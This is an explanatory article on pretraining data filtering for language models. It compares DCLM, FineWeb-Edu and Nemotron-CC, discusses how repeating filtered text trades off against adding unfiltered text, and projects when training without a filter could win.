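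The model would actually see much of that text more often, because DCLM's developers removed duplicates only within separate portions of the pool. *Nemotron-CC* reports that about 80% of the filtered set consists of near-copies, which leaves about 1 trillion unique tokens. A 15-trillion-token run would cover those tokens 15 times, and it would cover FineWeb-Edu's 0.2 trillion unique tokens 75 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text is worth clearly less than new text after about four passes.

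### The case against discarding 90%

NVIDIA's researchers built *Nemotron-CC* for long training runs and tried to keep more text without lowering benchmark scores. They combined several classifiers and stopped applying simple filtering rules to pages that a classifier rated highly. The rules had been discarding 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as good. Exempting those pages raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5% and left the average on other tasks almost unchanged.

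They also had a language model rewrite pages, which produced 1.9 trillion tokens of new text. They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, 73% of which came from the dataset under test.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique tokens from the web | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
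| Nemotron-CC, full | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The full Nemotron-CC dataset matched DCLM and contained over four times as much unique web text. But the smallest selection of Nemotron-CC performed best, so a strict filter was still the right choice for a run of this length.

The evidence for longer runs is less direct. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from a weighted version of Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and training length scored 65.3%, but its average lead over the ten tasks was only half a point. The two models differed in much more than their filters, and NVIDIA did not train a third model on 15 trillion tokens of strictly filtered text. The result therefore shows that the larger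 dataset is good enough for a long run, but not that a more strictly filtered one would have failed.

Rewriting documents can provide more text without loosening the filter. In another test, the researchers repeated the best documents eight times. When they replaced four of the repetitions with rewritten versions, the average score rose from 55.8% to 56.7%. However, they did not check whether the rewritten versions preserved the facts of the originals. The rewritten versions are also machine-written, so they are less suitable for a developer who filters to get human writing.

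### Repeating good text or adding worse text

The best threshold depends on how long a model trains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best-matching 10%. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the model trained on the full pool.

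Goyal and colleagues describe a model's error after $n$ examples as $an^b + d$. The exponent $b$ is negative, and the error falls faster when $b$ is further below zero. They assume that repetition weakens it exponentially, so that on viewing number $k+1$ it is

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of repetitions that halve it. Suppose (with invented figures) that $b$ is −0.2 for filtered pairs and −0.1 for unfiltered ones, and that $\tau$ is 5. After five repetitions, another look at a filtered pair is worth no more than a first look at an unfiltered pair. A developer should then start adding unfiltered pairs.

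The crossing point of 35 passes does not apply to language models. These image models learn by comparing each pair with many others, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of possible comparisons.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of training text, a reproduction of RefinedWeb and the smaller set that DCLM's classifier produces by keeping the top 10% of it. At several levels of computing power, ten passes over the smaller set produced better models than one pass over the larger set. This depended on increasing weight decay, which pulls a model's internal numbers toward zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorize repeated text.

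The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens in every case. With the usual weight decay, it scored 55.0 on DCLM's 22 tasks after one pass over new text, and 48.9 after ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. Repetition then lowered the score by less than the filter raised it.

Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than computing power. A few passes over RefinedWeb would then probably beat a very large number of passes over DCLM's set.

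A developer can also vary how many times each document is repeated instead of applying one threshold to all of them. Fang and colleagues tested this on a 280-billion-token sample of DCLM's set that kept its many duplicates. They built training sets of 138 billion tokens from the sample. Using documents and duplicates as they occurred in the sample gave a score of 34.1. Taking only the highest-rated documents and showing each about three times gave 40.4. The best method gave the top documents up to five copies and lower-rated ones progressively fewer, and scored 41.2. The last gain is small, but the method doesn't discard documents just because they fall slightly below a threshold.

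### Training without a filter

Earlier researchers had compared loose filters with strict ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with enough computing power needs a filter at all. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods built on human expertise tend to do worse than simple methods that make better use of computing power.

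The researchers could not train repeatedly on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and applied five filters to it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | pages with at least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | pages that do not repeat themselves too much | 45.3% | 304 million |
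| English | pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM | the top pages from RefinedWeb, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version and on the whole sample, varying the number of passes over the data. They measured the average loss on three other collections: English web text from C4, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, and the machine-written texts of Cosmopedia. The datasets ranked in much the same order on all three. The agreement matters because a model trained on unfiltered text could easily get the lowest loss on junk, but FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a strict filter chose.

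With little computation, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on it as on the four looser selections, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss of all, 3.37. The unfiltered sample beat even the English filter, although the test texts were in English and most of the pages that filter removed presumably were not.

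The DCLM filter left only 14 million tokens, which a model with a billion parameters can easily memorize, so the comparison may have been unfair. Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM's filtered text, more than the RefinedWeb filter had left. The unfiltered sample still produced better models when they were large enough and trained for long enough.

These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, whose largest model used more computation than these small experiments but had enough RefinedWeb text for a single pass. Mohri and colleagues kept training until even the unfiltered text had become repetitive. The amount of computation relative to the available text therefore matters more than total computation.

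### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to their sample. For one kind, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and joined them in random order, so the documents carried no information about language or the world. This junk made the 15-million-parameter model worse at predicting real text, but the harm shrank as models grew. Adding a small amount, equal to 20% of the sample, even helped slightly. They suggest that the junk may have helped by discouraging memorization, or because its spacing and word lengths resembled real text.

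The other kind of junk was new web pages with the words in each shuffled. Adding it again made a small model worse. But with 330 million parameters, adding up to several times the original sample in shuffled text improved predictions after about 11 billion tokens of training. Only the model trained with the largest addition, eight times the sample, had not caught up by 100 billion tokens, and its loss was still falling.

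A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. If the words of "The capital of France is Paris" are shuffled, a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related. The shuffled pages were also new to the model, whereas it had seen the original sample many times. The experiment therefore shows that damaged new text can be more useful than intact text the model has seen repeatedly, but it doesn't show that the damage is harmless.

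The one lasting drawback of training with shuffled pages was that the model lost its advantage when predicting a document's first token, because at that point a model has no evidence of whether the words will be in order. Mohri and colleagues expect this drawback to persist in larger models but to matter little in practice.

They offer a simple mathematical model of why size helps. Suppose that the data contain $\rho$ separate patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$, and that a model has room for $r$ of them. The best it can do is learn the $r$ strongest, which leaves an avoidable error of

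$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2.$$

If two useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and a junk pattern has strength 2, a model with room for two patterns learns the stronger useful one and the junk. A model with room for three learns them all, so the junk no longer displaces the weaker useful pattern. This result assumes that inputs from different patterns never overlap, so the input always determines which pattern applies. That is plausible when the junk is random strings, but not when it is a false medical page written like a true one.

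### When no filter would be best

Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing point moves as the sample grows, so that they could apply their findings to the whole 240-trillion-token pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a 670-million-token sample to beat RefinedWeb, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. A 15-fold increase in sample size therefore required about 150 times as much total training. Larger models needed fewer passes, and an 80-million-parameter model never reached a crossing point on the largest sample.

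They extrapolated in two ways. One assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both put the crossing point near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They estimated computation with the standard formula

$$C = 6MN,$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of training tokens. At 600 tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement between the two totals is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because they describe very different models.

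The projection also extends measurements on at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, and some of those measurements were extrapolated from shorter runs. It compares the full pool only with RefinedWeb, so it cannot show whether a milder filter would still be better than the full pool at $10^{30}$ operations.

Current training runs are far below the projected crossing point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below $10^{26}$ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of that point. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this figure includes training after pretraining. Mohri and colleagues use a higher estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ for the largest runs, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030, which would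 still be ten times too small.

But developers may have reason to loosen their filters much sooner. At 600 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 100 trillion tokens. That is 26 passes over DCLM's filtered set, far more than the ten that Fang and colleagues tested. It would take fewer than three passes over the text that DCLM feeds to its classifier. A model with more parameters would need fewer tokens for the same computation, so the right threshold also depends on the size of the model. But a filter that works well in a small experiment is probably too strict for a much longer run on the same pool.

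How soon a filter stops helping also depends on how success is measured. Kaplan describes pretraining loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Wettig and colleagues found that filters can improve a model's answers to questions while worsening its predictions of general text, so a comparison based on loss may favor unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues saw roughly the same trends on three question-answering benchmarks, though with much noisier results. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or the effects of training after pretraining.

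### Problems that more computing does not solve

Random strings waste computation, which a developer with enough computing power can tolerate, but false statements can change what the model learns. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would get the capital of France wrong if it were trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen."

They describe this with a model that answers a question according to how often similar training texts give each answer. Let $P$ be the share of those texts that are right, $h$ the share of right texts that a filter keeps, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

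$$-\log\left(P + (1-P)\frac{f}{h}\right).$$

If 60% of the texts are correct and the filter keeps 90% of those but only 45% of the wrong ones, the correct share rises to 75%. If it keeps both at the same rate, the share stays at 60%. A filter that selects for polished writing may keep both at nearly the same rate, since Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter gave reliable and unreliable news sites about the same scores. A very strict filter can do harm by deleting most of the correct texts on an obscure question.

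To see how common contradictions are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, compare them with the correct answers. Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. The balance was similar in biology and astronomy, and in world religions they found no contradictions. However, they chose subjects with rare keywords, and few people have a reason to publish false answers to genetics questions. The ratio might be very different for topics like miracle cures and election rumors.

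The case for filtering out dangerous knowledge may strengthen as models grow. If a large model can learn from pages whose words are out of order, it can probably learn from a few intact pages about making a pathogen more dangerous. A lower loss on general text would not justify keeping such pages.

Machine-written text is a separate problem that these experiments barely address. DCLM's pool predates most of it, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more of it would do harm. A large model might handle it as easily as random strings, or might copy the errors and habits of earlier models. Training on an unfiltered crawl from 2026 would test this, but the developer would need to measure factual accuracy and variety as well as loss.
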